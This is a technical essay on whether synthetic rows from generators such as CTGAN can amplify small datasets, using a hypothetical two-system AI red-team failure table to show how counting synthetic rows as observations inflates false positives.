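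The generated points were closer to the truth than the 100 points the GAN had learned from. Ten thousand of them were as accurate as 150 to 500 real points, depending on the number of intervals, and the gain was largest with 50 intervals. Accuracy stopped improving somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 generated points. Generating many more points than the GAN had trained on was therefore useful, although each one improved accuracy much less than a real point would.

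The result is consistent with the data processing inequality because the comparison is with a crude use of the real data. With 100 points and 50 intervals, each interval should contain two points on average, but chance will leave six or seven empty. A plain count estimates the share of each empty interval as zero when it is really 2%, because it treats each interval separately and ignores the points on either side. A neural network of this kind tends to produce smooth curves, which pass through a gap at roughly the height of the neighbouring intervals. The true curve was smooth too, so this usually improved the estimate.

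Some of the smoothing was deliberate. To prevent overfitting, Butter and colleagues added a little random noise to the training points each time the network used them, and randomly switched off half of the units in most layers. Both choices make it harder for the network to reproduce the exact positions of 100 points.

The pattern of gains fits this explanation. When the points formed a two-dimensional ring, the improvement was largest where they were dense and smaller towards the outside, where the network had few neighbouring points to interpolate between. In five dimensions, with 500 training points, the generated sample was as accurate as a real sample nearly four times the size of the training set when the researchers used 243 cells, and about 25 times the size when they used 7,776. A sample of 500 must leave most of the 7,776 cells empty, so a plain count was nearly useless there and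 almost any reasonable smoothing would have beaten it.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Butter and colleagues also fitted a curve directly to the same 100 points. They assumed that the true curve consisted of two bell curves and estimated the two means, two widths and relative height. The fitted curve was as accurate as about 300 real points with 10 intervals, 500 with 20 and nearly 1,000 with 50. It was more accurate than the GAN and required no generated rows. Both methods used the same data, so the fit's advantage came from assuming the correct formula rather than only that the curve is smooth.

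Diefenbacher and colleagues explain this with an even simpler example. Suppose someone has 10 noisy points from a parabola and wants to find where it is lowest. The bottom of a parabola fitted to all 10 points is a much better guess than the lowest point, because the fit uses the knowledge that the curve is a parabola. A generator's inductive bias works in the same way but is weaker, since it amounts to little more than a preference for smoothness. They add that the same bias can be used in other ways. Someone who trained a generator on the 10 points and then fitted a parabola to its output should not expect a better answer than from fitting the points directly.

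A good model can therefore improve a weak analysis but not an optimal one. Matchev and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of an analysis that randomly discards half of its input before doing anything else. If a GAN trained on all n records supplies it with a very large sample, the analysis can recover what it would have lost. The GAN then appears to double the data, although the analysis could avoid the loss without a GAN by keeping all its records.

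Assuming smoothness also doesn't determine a single answer, because many smooth curves fit the same 100 points about equally well. Matchev and colleagues point out that no smoothing method is best in every case or guaranteed to approach the truth. Butter and colleagues knew the true curve in their experiment, so they could confirm that smoothing had helped. A safety team with 120 sessions can't make that check because it doesn't know the true pattern of failures.

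### The amplification factor and its estimation

Physicists summarise the gain as an amplification factor:

G = n_equiv / n

Here n is the number of real records used for training, and n_equiv is the number of real records that would describe the truth as accurately as an unlimited synthetic sample. A factor above 1 means that the synthetic sample is more accurate than the real one by the chosen measure, and a factor below 1 means that it is less accurate.

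The choice of measure can change the factor greatly. In *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of a bell curve that lies between 0 and 0.5, which is about 19%, when the curve's width is known but its mean is not. Counting how many of n real points fall in that range gives an estimate with a variance of about 0.154/n. Estimating the mean from all n points and calculating the share from the fitted curve gives a variance of only about 0.002/n, because a small error in the mean hardly changes the share. The ratio of the two variances gives a G of about 70.

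The factor of 70 in this calculation comes entirely from knowing the shape and width of the curve, with no neural network involved. The same knowledge does not improve the estimate of the mean, as the numerical test by Matchev and colleagues showed, because the average of the real points already makes the best use of them. The same sample and nearly the same fitted model can thus have an amplification factor of 70 for one question and 1 for another.

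In real applications nobody knows the true distribution, so the factor has to be estimated. Bahl and colleagues do this by measuring how much the generator's answer varies. They use either an ensemble of separately trained networks or a Bayesian network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. If the share of generated points in some region averages p and its variance between versions of the generator is v, then

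n_equiv = p(1 − p) / v

The estimates were good in easy cases and less reliable in harder ones. For points in a two-dimensional ring, the estimated factor was about 7, reasonably close to the true factor. In the four-dimensional version, the estimate was 2.8, but the true factor was only 1.3. In the sparse outer tail, the method predicted factors below 1 in two dimensions and close to 0 in four, correctly indicating that amplification had failed.

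A stricter measure, which is sensitive to any difference between generated and real data, gave much lower factors. For the two-dimensional ring, a check against a large reserved set of real points gave a factor of 3.8 for distance from the centre but only about 0.05 for all the coordinates together. The network had learned the distance well, but by the stricter measure its whole output was equivalent to about 50 real points, compared with the 1,000 it had trained on.

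Bahl and colleagues warn that when the training set is too small to estimate the uncertainty reliably, the estimated factor is also unreliable and may be too optimistic. This is a serious problem for a table with five failures. Ensembles are easy to misuse here, because networks that differ only in their random starting values all learn from the same sample. Diefenbacher and colleagues note that such an ensemble measures only the variation caused by the starting values. To include the uncertainty of the sample, each network needs its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the original records.

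Suppose a team trains ten CTGANs on the same 120 sessions, and their pooled failure rates average 4.2% with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The formula gives an n_equiv of about 490 and a factor of about 4. But the ten rates are close together because the generators were trained on the same records, so the standard deviation leaves out the sampling error they share. The failure rate in the 120 real sessions, based on only five failures, has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Including that error would make the factor no higher than 1.

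Researchers also know little about how far these results apply to CTGAN, which is a conditional generator. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe the amplification of conditional generators as unexplored.

### Resolution and the tails

A separate argument limits how many rows are worth generating. Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, consider a histogram of a continuous variable. With very narrow bars, random fluctuations hide the shape of the distribution, and with very wide bars the shape is lost. A histogram of N points works well with somewhere between about N^(1/3) and N^(1/2) bars. The real sample can support at most about n^(1/2) bars. If the bars stay the same, a larger generated sample keeps the number of bars within the useful range until it reaches

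m = n^1.5

For 100 training points the limit is 1,000 generated points, close to where the errors in the experiment by Butter and colleagues levelled off. For the 120 sessions it would be about 1,300. Amplifying the generated sample again doesn't get around the limit. Watts and Crow conclude that enlarging a sample can improve some statistical results but doesn't add information or increase resolution beyond that of the original data.

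Generated points aren't equivalent to real ones, even within the limit. Watts and Crow used a simple copying algorithm to expand 2,000 points from a skewed distribution to 90,000, almost exactly their limit. They compared these with the true curve, using a statistic that should be close to 1 when the fit is good. The statistic was 1.1 for 90,000 independently simulated points and 14.4 for the amplified ones, largely because the usual error bars were much too small.

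The argument also depends on a continuous variable, whose resolution can be traded for more points. It might apply to the number of turns in a session, but not to a pass-or-fail column, which has only two values and so no resolution to give up.

The largest amplification factors come from a different kind of network. In *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026) trained networks to imitate a computationally demanding physics calculation that gives the relative probability of each possible collision. In one test, only 3 of a million training points fell in an extreme range of momentum, yet the network's predictions there were as accurate as 60,000 simulated collisions, an amplification factor of 20,000. By the stricter measure, the factor was still about 2,700. The gains grew towards the tails, where ordinary generators do worst.

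These networks had better information to learn from than an ordinary generator does. The physics calculation gave the exact value of a smooth function at every training point, so a few thousand values could determine the function even where there was almost no data. An ordinary generator is trained only on where the sample points fell. A red-team session provides even less information, because it yields a single pass or failure from a system whose failure probability under those conditions might be 2% or 20%. To get comparable data, testers would need to know the exact failure probability for every kind of attack they tried.

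### One failure rate or many small cells

Synthetic rows cannot improve an estimate of the overall failure rate. For a single fixed rate, the counts of failures and sessions contain all the information the sample has about it, and the observed share of failures already has the lowest variance that Fisher information allows for an unbiased estimate. At best, a generator would reproduce System A's 4 failures in 60 sessions.

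Estimating rates for particular kinds of session is more promising, because a small cell in a table resembles one of the narrow intervals in the physics experiments. In the closest study, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) used CTGAN to estimate how accurately a predictive model performs on small groups, such as older Black people in a census table. They trained CTGAN on the real test set, generated many more records for the small group and tested the predictive model on them. They report more accurate estimates than from the real test data alone, but acknowledge that the procedure adds no new information. They attribute the gain to relationships that the generator learns from the whole table and applies to the small group.

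The researchers in the study ran the predictive model on every synthetic person, so its predictions were real even though the people and the correct answers were not. A synthetic safety table like the two-system one lacks this advantage, because CTGAN would generate the outcome column as well and neither AI system would run.

A team can get the same kind of gain without a generator by using partial pooling. Suppose the 120 sessions fall into 12 cells of 10, one for each combination of system, attack type and short or long conversation, and the true failure rates average 4.2% across the cells, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Partial pooling estimates each cell's rate as a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. Under these assumptions, the best weights are about 19% for the cell's result and 81% for the overall result. A cell with no failures gets an estimate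 of 3.4% instead of 0%, and a cell with one failure gets 5.3% instead of 10%.

| Quantity estimated | Typical error, plain count | Typical error, partial pooling | Gain, in equivalent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in one cell | 6.2 points | 3.2 points | about 4 times |
| Failure rate over all cells | 1.8 points | 1.8 points | none |

The gain for individual cells is similar to what Butter and colleagues found with their GAN. The estimate of the overall rate does not improve, because the twelve pooled estimates average to exactly the observed 5 failures in 120.

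Beating the plain count in the cells is too easy a test of whether CTGAN has learned anything useful. A generator that ignored every relationship between the columns would give each cell the overall failure rate. Its typical error in this example would be about 3.4 points, so by the measure in the table it would be worth more than three times the real data. In Shrivastava's benchmark, CTGAN trained on 200 rows was barely better than such a generator.

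Regression can also estimate the failure rate in the cell that made synthetic rows attractive, long role-play attacks on System B, which nobody tried. If the rates in the other cells don't constrain the rate in this one, the real records have a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two values of it, and adding a thousand synthetic sessions wouldn't change that. To estimate the rate, the team has to assume some connection with the other cells. A logistic regression might assume that role-play, long conversations and System B each multiply the odds of failure by a fixed amount. The team can state that assumption in one sentence, as it can with a Bayesian prior, and calculate an error bar that depends on it, whereas the corresponding assumption in a CTGAN is spread over more than 100,000 weights.

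All of these methods do badly when failures are concentrated in one cell. If three of the five failures had occurred in a single cell of 10 sessions, the plain count would put that cell's failure rate at 30%, while partial pooling with the weights above would put it at 9%. The 9% estimate is better if failure rates vary as little as the team assumed. But if the team has found an attack that works far better than the others, pooling hides most of the evidence for it, and a generator that smoothed the table to the same degree would too.

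## False positives when synthetic rows are counted as observations

Suppose the team's generator neither distorts nor memorises the two-system table, and the team uses it to make the table ten times longer with both failure rates unchanged. As in the photocopied table, System A now has 40 failures in 600 rows and System B has 10. A common test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error to get a z-score, and researchers usually report a difference when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The difference is 5 percentage points in both the real table and the longer one, but the standard error falls from 3.6 points to 1.2, so z rises from about 1.4 to about 4.3. Two systems with equal failure rates would produce a z-score at least that far from zero about once in 70,000 studies.

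The team would need fewer than 600 rows. The z-score grows with the square root of the number of rows, so if the rates stayed the same, about 123 synthetic rows per system would be enough to bring it above 1.96.

### What the usual standard error leaves out

The standard error of 1.2 points measures how much the result would change if the team drew another 600 rows per system from the same generator. But if the 60 real sessions had gone differently, the team would have ended up with a different generator, and the usual formula ignores this. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2014), in *Practical data synthesis for large samples*, derived a correction while preparing synthetic extracts of confidential British census and health records. The variance has the same two parts as in the bell-curve test by Matchev and colleagues. If a single record has variance σ², the average of m synthetic rows has variance

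σ² (1/m + 1/n)

The naive analysis keeps only the first term and leaves out the chance variation in the real sample. Multiplying its standard error by a simple factor restores the second term:

corrected standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + m/n)

With 600 rows from 60 sessions, the factor is √11, or about 3.3. The standard error rises from 1.2 to 3.8 points, and z falls from 4.3 to 1.3. The corrected z is slightly lower than the 1.4 from the real table because the correction allows for chance variation in the synthetic rows. The generator in this example happened to reproduce the rates exactly, but an analyst who saw only its output couldn't know that. If the team generated a million rows at the same rates, the corrected z would rise to 1.4, and adding more rows wouldn't raise it further.

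### The error rate of the naive test

The same factor determines how often a naive test reports a difference between two identical systems. A correct z-score, Z, would then follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The naive score is too large by a factor of √(1 + m/n), so it passes 1.96 whenever

|Z| > 1.96 / √(1 + m/n)

The chance of a false positive is the type 1 error rate, which should be 5%. The last column of the table below covers a team that adds the synthetic rows to the real rows instead of replacing the real rows with them.

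| Synthetic rows per real row | Type 1 error rate, synthetic rows only | Type 1 error rate, real and synthetic rows together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 7% |
| 1 | 17% | 22% |
| 10 | 55% | 57% |
| 100 | 85% | 85% |

With ten synthetic rows per real row, more than half of all comparisons between identical systems would falsely show a difference. Confidence intervals fail at the same rate, so a nominal 95% interval from the synthetic rows would contain the true value only 45% of the time. The error rate approaches 100% as m, the ratio of synthetic to real rows, grows.

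Keeping the real sessions in the table makes the naive test slightly worse than using synthetic rows alone. The combined estimate is somewhat more accurate, but the synthetic rows repeat the chance errors of the real ones. Because the test treats them as independent observations, the reported standard error shrinks by more than the true one.

The normal approximation is rough when failures are this rare, but a calculation with exact counts gives a similar answer. If both systems truly fail in 4.2% of sessions, and a generator copies the observed rates into a table ten times as long, the naive z-test gives a false positive in about 51% of studies.

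### CTGAN against a known answer

All of these error rates assume an ideal generator. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) tested actual generators, including CTGAN. They invented a disease and wrote the rules connecting five columns: age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death, so they knew the right answer to every question they asked of the data. For example, patients had a 50% chance of being randomly assigned the therapy, which cut the odds of death by about 39%.

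In each run they drew a sample of n patients, trained the generators on it, and generated n synthetic patients with each. They estimated 17 quantities from the synthetic patients with standard formulas. They repeated this 200 times at each of five sample sizes from 50 to 5,000. The simpler generators were Synthpop, which in this experiment fitted an ordinary regression model to most columns in turn, and Bayesian networks, which store the probability of each value given the columns it depends on. The deep generators were CTGAN and TVAE, each tested with default settings and again after tuning.

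The spread of the 200 estimates gives the true standard error, which we can compare with the naive formula's. With m equal to n, an ideal generator would make the naive figure 29% too small, because 1/√2 is about 0.71. The actual errors, at n = 50 and then n = 5,000, were as follows.

| Quantity | Synthpop | CTGAN, default | CTGAN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | −40%, −27% | −66%, −96% | −46%, −79% |
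| Share given therapy | −33%, −31% | −52%, −98% | +131%, −57% |
| Share who died | −25%, −14% | −57%, −97% | −10%, −47% |
| Effect of age on death | −34%, −30% | −38%, −79% | −9%, −1% |

Synthpop was usually not far from the ideal figure, but CTGAN with default settings was much worse. The share of patients who died is most like a failure rate, and 50 patients is close to the 60 sessions per system in the two-system table. With 50 patients, the naive standard error for that share was less than half the true one. Even ignoring bias, a test using that standard error would give a false positive about 40% of the time. The correction would lower that rate only to about 23%.

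In a few cases the naive standard error was too large. In the most extreme case, the share given therapy at n = 50, the tuned CTGAN's estimates varied less than half as much as the formula predicted. If the rows were independent, chance alone would make the share vary at least as much as predicted, so something must have linked the rows within a table or the repetitions with one another. Perhaps the runs shared random numbers, or the network's rescaling of values across each batch made the batches unusually alike. This overestimate doesn't protect against false positives at larger n, since at n = 5,000 the naive standard error for the same quantity was 57% too small.

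### Associations that disappeared

The tuned CTGAN's estimates clustered around the wrong answer, even though its standard error in the last row of the table was only 1% too small at n = 5,000. Its relative bias for the effect of age on death was −98%, so the average estimate was almost zero. For the effect of therapy on death, the bias was −105% at n = 50 and −101% at n = 5,000, so the synthetic patients showed essentially no benefit from a treatment that worked. With 5,000 patients, a 95% interval for this effect extends only about 0.11 either side of the estimate on the log-odds scale. The true effect is −0.5, so an interval centred near zero would almost never include it.

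The tuning may have caused this. Decruyenaere and colleagues tried 419 combinations of settings and scored them on how closely each column, taken separately, matched the real one. At n = 5,000, the tuned version scored 0.988 on this measure and the default version 0.933. The score did not measure whether connections between columns were kept, and the chosen settings switched off 89% of the generator's units at random during training. The default version kept a connection between age and death but overestimated it by 22% on average at n = 5,000, and its individual estimates varied far more than the naive formula implied.

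A safety team could easily make the same mistake. If it tuned CTGAN until the outcome column and the system column each looked right on its own, it might get a table in which System A and System B failed equally often. Counting enough of these rows as observations would give a very narrow interval around no difference, whatever the true difference was.

### Why more real data made it worse

With real samples, the standard error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), so 100 times as many records make it 10 times smaller. Decruyenaere and colleagues estimated the size of this exponent for each generator. Synthpop's was close to 0.5 throughout. The tuned CTGAN's was 0.40 for mean age and 0.19 for the share given therapy. At 0.19, 100 times as many records reduce the error by a factor of only 2.4. With default settings, CTGAN's exponent for mean age was 0.03, so precision improved almost not at all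 between 50 patients and 5,000.

The naive formula always assumes an exponent of 0.5. As the real sample grew, the standard error from this formula fell faster than the true one, so most of CTGAN's figures in the table are worse at 5,000 real rows than at 50. The bias in the therapy effect didn't shrink as the sample grew.

The same problem appeared in real data. Decruyenaere and colleagues treated 45,222 people in a census dataset as a whole population, drew samples of 5,000 from it, and trained CTGAN with default settings on each. Three of the 200 training runs failed because of a software error. In the other 197, CTGAN's estimate of mean age was only 1.6% too low on average, but the naive 95% interval contained the true mean in just 24 runs (12%), and the corrected interval in 26 (13%). The true standard error was about 16 times the naive one, while the correction multiplies the naive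 one by only 1.4 when m equals n.

| Coverage of 95% intervals, n = 5,000 | Real data | Synthpop, naive | Synthpop, corrected | CTGAN, naive | CTGAN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 95.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Effect of age on income | 98.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% | 59.4% | 77.2% |

Synthpop's naive coverage for mean age was almost exactly the 83% that the formula predicts for an ideal generator, and the correction brought it back to 95%. The correction worked less well for the effect of age on income. Synthpop generated age by resampling the real ages, but it generated income last, from all the other synthetic columns, so errors had more chances to build up.

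This comparison was somewhat unfair to CTGAN. For the invented disease data, Synthpop and one of the Bayesian networks were given the correct list of which columns depend on which, and five columns are too few to make good use of a deep network. But another Bayesian network had to learn the dependencies from the data, and its standard errors at n = 5,000 were still mostly close to the ideal pattern or better. Decruyenaere and colleagues didn't test diffusion models or language models, but they expect both to have the same problems.

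### Where the correction breaks down

The second term of the formula σ²(1/m + 1/n) rests on the strong assumption that the generator's value for a quantity, such as System A's failure rate, is as accurate as an estimate made directly from the real sample. This is often true for a simple generator. For example, if the generator just stores each system's observed failure rate and draws passes and failures at that rate, its error is exactly the sampling error of the 60 sessions.

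CTGAN's failure rate also depends on the random starting weights, the order of the batches and when training stops. Suppose these shift it by about 4 percentage points between training runs. The real sample's standard error for System A is 3.2 points, so the total standard error is √(3.2² + 4²), or about 5.1. With an unlimited number of synthetic rows, the corrected standard error would still be 3.2, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate about 78% of the time. If the team had 600 real sessions and the training noise stayed at 4 points, coverage would fall to about 37%, because the formula would give a standard error of only 1 point.

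Synthetic rows also introduce a systematic error that statisticians call regularisation bias. Deep networks need some regularisation to prevent overfitting, and developers choose the amount by looking at an overall score. A setting that gives a good overall score might still make the estimated failure rate too high or the estimated difference between two systems too small. The bias differs from one quantity to the next, and Decruyenaere and colleagues see little prospect of a general formula for it.

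A simple generator isn't necessarily safe for inference either. Synthpop used an ordinary linear regression for the skewed biomarker and overestimated its mean by 7% at n = 50. The Bayesian network with the correct dependencies divided age into bands and underestimated the effect of age on death by 58% at n = 5,000. Raab and colleagues say their results hold for large samples, and only if the real data came from the same model that generates the synthetic data. They consider this second condition highly unlikely to be exactly true outside simulations.

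### Combining several synthetic tables

Statisticians had a way to handle this uncertainty long before CTGAN. In 1993, Donald Rubin proposed synthetic data to protect privacy. He treated the people outside the sample as missing data, which analysts could fill in several times to see how much the answers differed. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin turned this idea into a working four-step method in 2003.

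1. Fit a statistical model to the real data.
2. Draw a plausible set of parameters for the model, given the uncertainty that the real data leave.
3. Generate a synthetic table from those parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K tables, and analyse each one as if it were real.

The final estimate is the average over the K tables. If v̄ is the average of the naive variances and b is the variance of the estimates between tables, the variance of the final estimate is

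T = b(1 + 1/K) − v̄

The tables differ partly because each has its own parameters and partly because each is a random draw of rows, and b includes both sources of variation. The naive variance v̄ measures the second, so b − v̄ leaves the first, which is the uncertainty that comes from the real sample.

The rule requires the analyst to draw new parameters for every table. For example, System A had 4 failures in 60 sessions, a rate of 6.7%, and an analyst might generate 20 synthetic tables of 60 rows each. If the analyst draws a new failure rate for each table, some tables might use 4% and others 10%, and the rule gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. If every table uses 6.7%, the tables differ only through the random draw of rows. Then b is about equal to v̄, the two nearly cancel, and the rule gives 0.7 points, which overstates the precision about fivefold.

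The rule is also unstable with few tables. If the synthetic tables are the same size as the real one and K is 5, T is negative about one time in five, which is impossible for a variance. Raab and colleagues show that analysts can often avoid this problem. If they would analyse the real and synthetic data in the same way, and both are simple random samples, they can use v̄(m/n + 1/K), where m is the number of rows in each synthetic table. This formula needs no subtraction and no new parameters for each table. It also works with a single table, where it reduces to the correction described earlier. For the 20 tables that all use a rate of 6.7%, it gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Adding more tables can't bring that below 3.2 points, the standard error from the 60 real sessions.

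Jerome Reiter derived a different rule for tables that keep some real values and replace others:

T = v̄ + b/K

A safety team might use this rule if it keeps the real systems, attack types and testers and generates only the outcomes. The appendix of *Private Tabular Survey Data Products through Synthetic Microdata Generation* (2021) pairs the rule with a t distribution, which widens the interval when there are few tables. v̄ is large enough only if the synthetic table has as many rows as the real one. If the tables are ten times as long, the analyst must multiply v̄ by 10 to avoid the naive error of counting synthetic rows as observations.

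All these rules rely on large samples. *Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023) assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, which should be reasonable when n is large. An estimate based on System B's single failure falls far short of that condition.

A further difficulty is that training a CTGAN produces only one set of weights, with no range of plausible alternatives to draw from. The nearest substitute is an ensemble of CTGANs, each trained on a different resample of the 120 real sessions. But about 37% of the resamples would omit System B's only failure, so the CTGANs trained on them would have no example of it failing. Retraining also does not reduce regularisation bias, which would push all the synthetic tables in the same direction.

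### Shifting the synthetic rows

*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to correct CTGAN's output without retraining the model. To correct an average, the analyst first generates a very large sample, perhaps a million rows, to find the generator's own average. The analyst subtracts this from the real data's average and adds the difference to every synthetic value.

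Suppose a million synthetic rows for System A have a failure rate of 9%, but the real rate is 6.7%. The analyst corrects the average by subtracting the difference, 0.023, from each outcome. A failure changes from 1 to 0.977, and a pass from 0 to −0.023, so the rows no longer look like records of passes and failures.

Regression effects take more work to correct. The analyst calculates the difference between the effect in the real data and the effect in the generator's output, adjusting for the other columns. The analyst then shifts each synthetic outcome by that difference multiplied by the row's treatment value minus the value predicted from the other columns. Calculating the difference requires the generator to produce many rows for each combination of the other columns' values in the real data, and not every generator can.

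Once the shift removes the generator's error in a quantity, the variance is again about σ²(1/m + 1/n), and the factor √(1 + m/n) works as intended. Decruyenaere and colleagues tested this in another invented dataset, with 250 repetitions at each sample size. For mean age, the corrected 95% intervals had about the right coverage at every size from 50 to 5,000 with both CTGAN and TVAE, and CTGAN's exponent rose from 0.01 to 0.50. For the effect of a therapy on blood pressure, the method restored coverage with TVAE but only improved it with CTGAN, whose exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.43.

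They think the remaining shortfall probably arose because they used the same records to train the generator and to calculate the shift. Using separate records for each would help, but it would leave a small study with very little data for either step. Half of the two-system table would contain only two or three failures.

One of their case studies is structured like a comparison between two AI systems. They treated 19,285 patients from a large stroke trial as a population in which the risk of death was 0.9 percentage points lower with aspirin than without. They then drew samples of 500 and generated 500 synthetic patients from each. In 7 of the first 15 repetitions, the interval from the unshifted synthetic data excluded the true difference, even with the corrected standard error. After they shifted the death rate in each treatment group, all 15 intervals contained the true difference. They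 had first tried the settings from their own simulation, but these gave biased estimates, so they switched to the defaults of another software package. They could detect the bias because they could compare the estimates with the whole population.

To use the method, the analyst needs the real data and the trained generator, and must know in advance which quantities to estimate, because each needs its own shift. Decruyenaere and colleagues leave correcting several quantities at once to future work. A safety team that meets these conditions already has the real data, and as the synthetic sample grows, the debiased result becomes equivalent to the result from that data. For long role-play attacks on System B, there is no real failure rate to shift the synthetic rows towards.

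The method makes more sense for its original purpose, which is to let outsiders reproduce an analysis without seeing confidential records.

### The state of the field in 2026

In their review, *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) warn that treating synthetic rows as equivalent to real observations often understates uncertainty and makes inference invalid. They also say that synthetic rows can increase the effective sample size if the generator's model is correct and accurately estimated. This is consistent with the gains in the physics experiments, but neither the claim nor those gains extend to an overall failure rate.

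Abdel-Azim and colleagues consider it more robust to base the conclusion on the real data and give synthetic rows a supporting role. For example, a team could use synthetic rows to choose the settings of a statistical test and then run the test only on the real sessions. If the test is valid at every setting, a poor generator can make it less sensitive but can't raise its type 1 error rate. Abdel-Azim and colleagues say that finding a general way to account for the uncertainty a generator adds is an open problem.

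The problem is hard partly because the error is difficult to observe. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) contrast it with training a predictive model on synthetic rows. A developer can test such a model on real records it has not seen, but nobody can look up a system's true failure rate to check whether an interval contains it. A team can still measure the false positive rate of its whole procedure, for example by shuffling the system labels and rerunning the procedure from the start.

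*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) presents a partial solution using past tasks that have real data. The analyst measures the generator's errors on those tasks and uses them to set the interval for a new one. The experiments covered opinion surveys and AI evaluations in which a model scored the answers. The guarantee depends on the new task being comparable to the old ones, so a team would need a set of earlier red-team studies, each with enough real sessions to measure the generator's errors.

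## Rare failures and comparisons between AI systems

Counting synthetic rows as observations is most misleading when the real sessions contain no failures. Suppose System B had passed all 60 of its sessions. The one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 4.9%. Suppose the team then trained CTGAN on those sessions and generated 6,000 rows, all passes. If an analyst entered those rows into the same formula as 6,000 clean sessions, the limit would fall to about 0.05%, although nobody had attacked System B again.

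### Why a clean record stays clean

The 6,000 synthetic rows were bound to be passes. *Synthetic data for ratemaking* (2025), a study of insurance data, notes that CTGAN chooses each condition from the values in its training table. If the outcome column contains only passes, neither the condition vector nor the generator's output has a slot for "failure". CTGAN would therefore produce 6,000 passes whether System B's true failure rate was zero or 4%, so those rows have a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two rates.

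Adding an empty "failure" category by hand wouldn't help, because log-frequency sampling never picks a category with no records. The GAN also can't generate a kind of failure that is missing from the test data. Suppose the outcome column records the kind of failure, and all of System A's failures were leaked passwords or harmful instructions. If System A would also delete a user's files under an attack nobody has tried, no synthetic row will show a deleted file.

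Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record can prove. The calculation compares a worrying failure rate p with an acceptable rate, for example one half as large. After n independent sessions without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 60 sessions and a p of 1%, the ratio is 0.74, so a clean record is only 1.35 times as probable at the acceptable rate as at the worrying one. Using 6,000 in the formula instead of 60 would raise that 1.35 to about 13 trillion.

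Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. By the data processing inequality, rescoring the results, aggregating them or generating synthetic rows from them cannot raise this ceiling. It takes 458 sessions without a failure to favour an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% over an unacceptable rate of 1% by a factor of 10, and 4,602 to favour 0.05% over 0.1% by the same factor.

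A better attack can reduce these numbers considerably. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign of adaptive attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean results to get the same effect from a fixed set of prompts that elicits harm 0.1% of the time from an unsafe system and 0.05% of the time from an acceptable one. To estimate the 90% figure, testers have to try the campaign on a reference model known to be unsafe. They also have to count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages in it, each based on the last reply.

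### Recombining a few failures

If the real table contains some failures, CTGAN can generate more, but it has to build them from those. The five failures in the two-system table might look like this (the details are invented).

| Failure | System | Attack type | Turns | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | role-play | 12 | 03 |
| 2 | A | role-play | 11 | 07 |
| 3 | A | role-play | 3 | 03 |
| 4 | A | hidden instruction in a file | 2 | 11 |
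| 5 | B | gradual escalation | 9 | 07 |

Two systems, three attack types, five turn counts and three testers make 90 combinations, and the team observed five of them. A synthetic failure might copy failure 1, a 12-turn role-play attack by tester 03, but change the system to System B. The row is a reasonable guess, since long role-play attacks worked on System A. But System B might have a filter that stops every role-play attack, and the team couldn't tell from the 120 records.

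Some red-teaming aims only to find examples of bad behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use as a kind of "existence proof", because a single real example proves that the system can behave that way. A synthetic failure can't prove this, because it comes with no reply from the system that anyone could read or try to reproduce.

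Transport researchers have studied the same problem. They often use a survey of a few per cent of a city's residents to simulate everyone, including people with combinations of characteristics that the survey missed. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (Tang, Lu and Feng, 2025) distinguishes sampling zeros, which are combinations that exist in the population but not in the sample, from structural zeros, which don't exist in the population either. In a red-team table, a long role-play attack on System B is a sampling zero, and a gradual escalation lasting one turn is a structural zero. According to *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025), most deep generators have no explicit way to tell the two apart.

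Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, measured how often a generator's new combinations are real. They treated a Montreal travel survey of 162,588 people as the whole population and trained a Wasserstein GAN on a random 1% of it. The training sample contained 628 of the full survey's 4,282 combinations of seven characteristics. About 90% of the synthetic people had a combination that occurred in the full survey, but most of those people had common combinations.

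The GAN did much worse on new combinations. The reported rates imply that it produced about 5,800 combinations that were absent from its training sample, and about 3,600 of these were also absent from the full survey. Abbasi and colleagues tried three training changes that encourage variety, but even with the best one, about half of the new combinations were absent from the survey. Some of the absent combinations may still exist in Montreal, because the survey covered only about 4% of the region's residents.

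Their GAN lacked CTGAN's conditioning, but some evidence suggests that CTGAN is also weak at this task. *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys* (2026) compared CTGAN and TVAE with a new generator. CTGAN and TVAE often matched the survey statistics about as well as the new generator, but they covered less of the population beyond the training sample.

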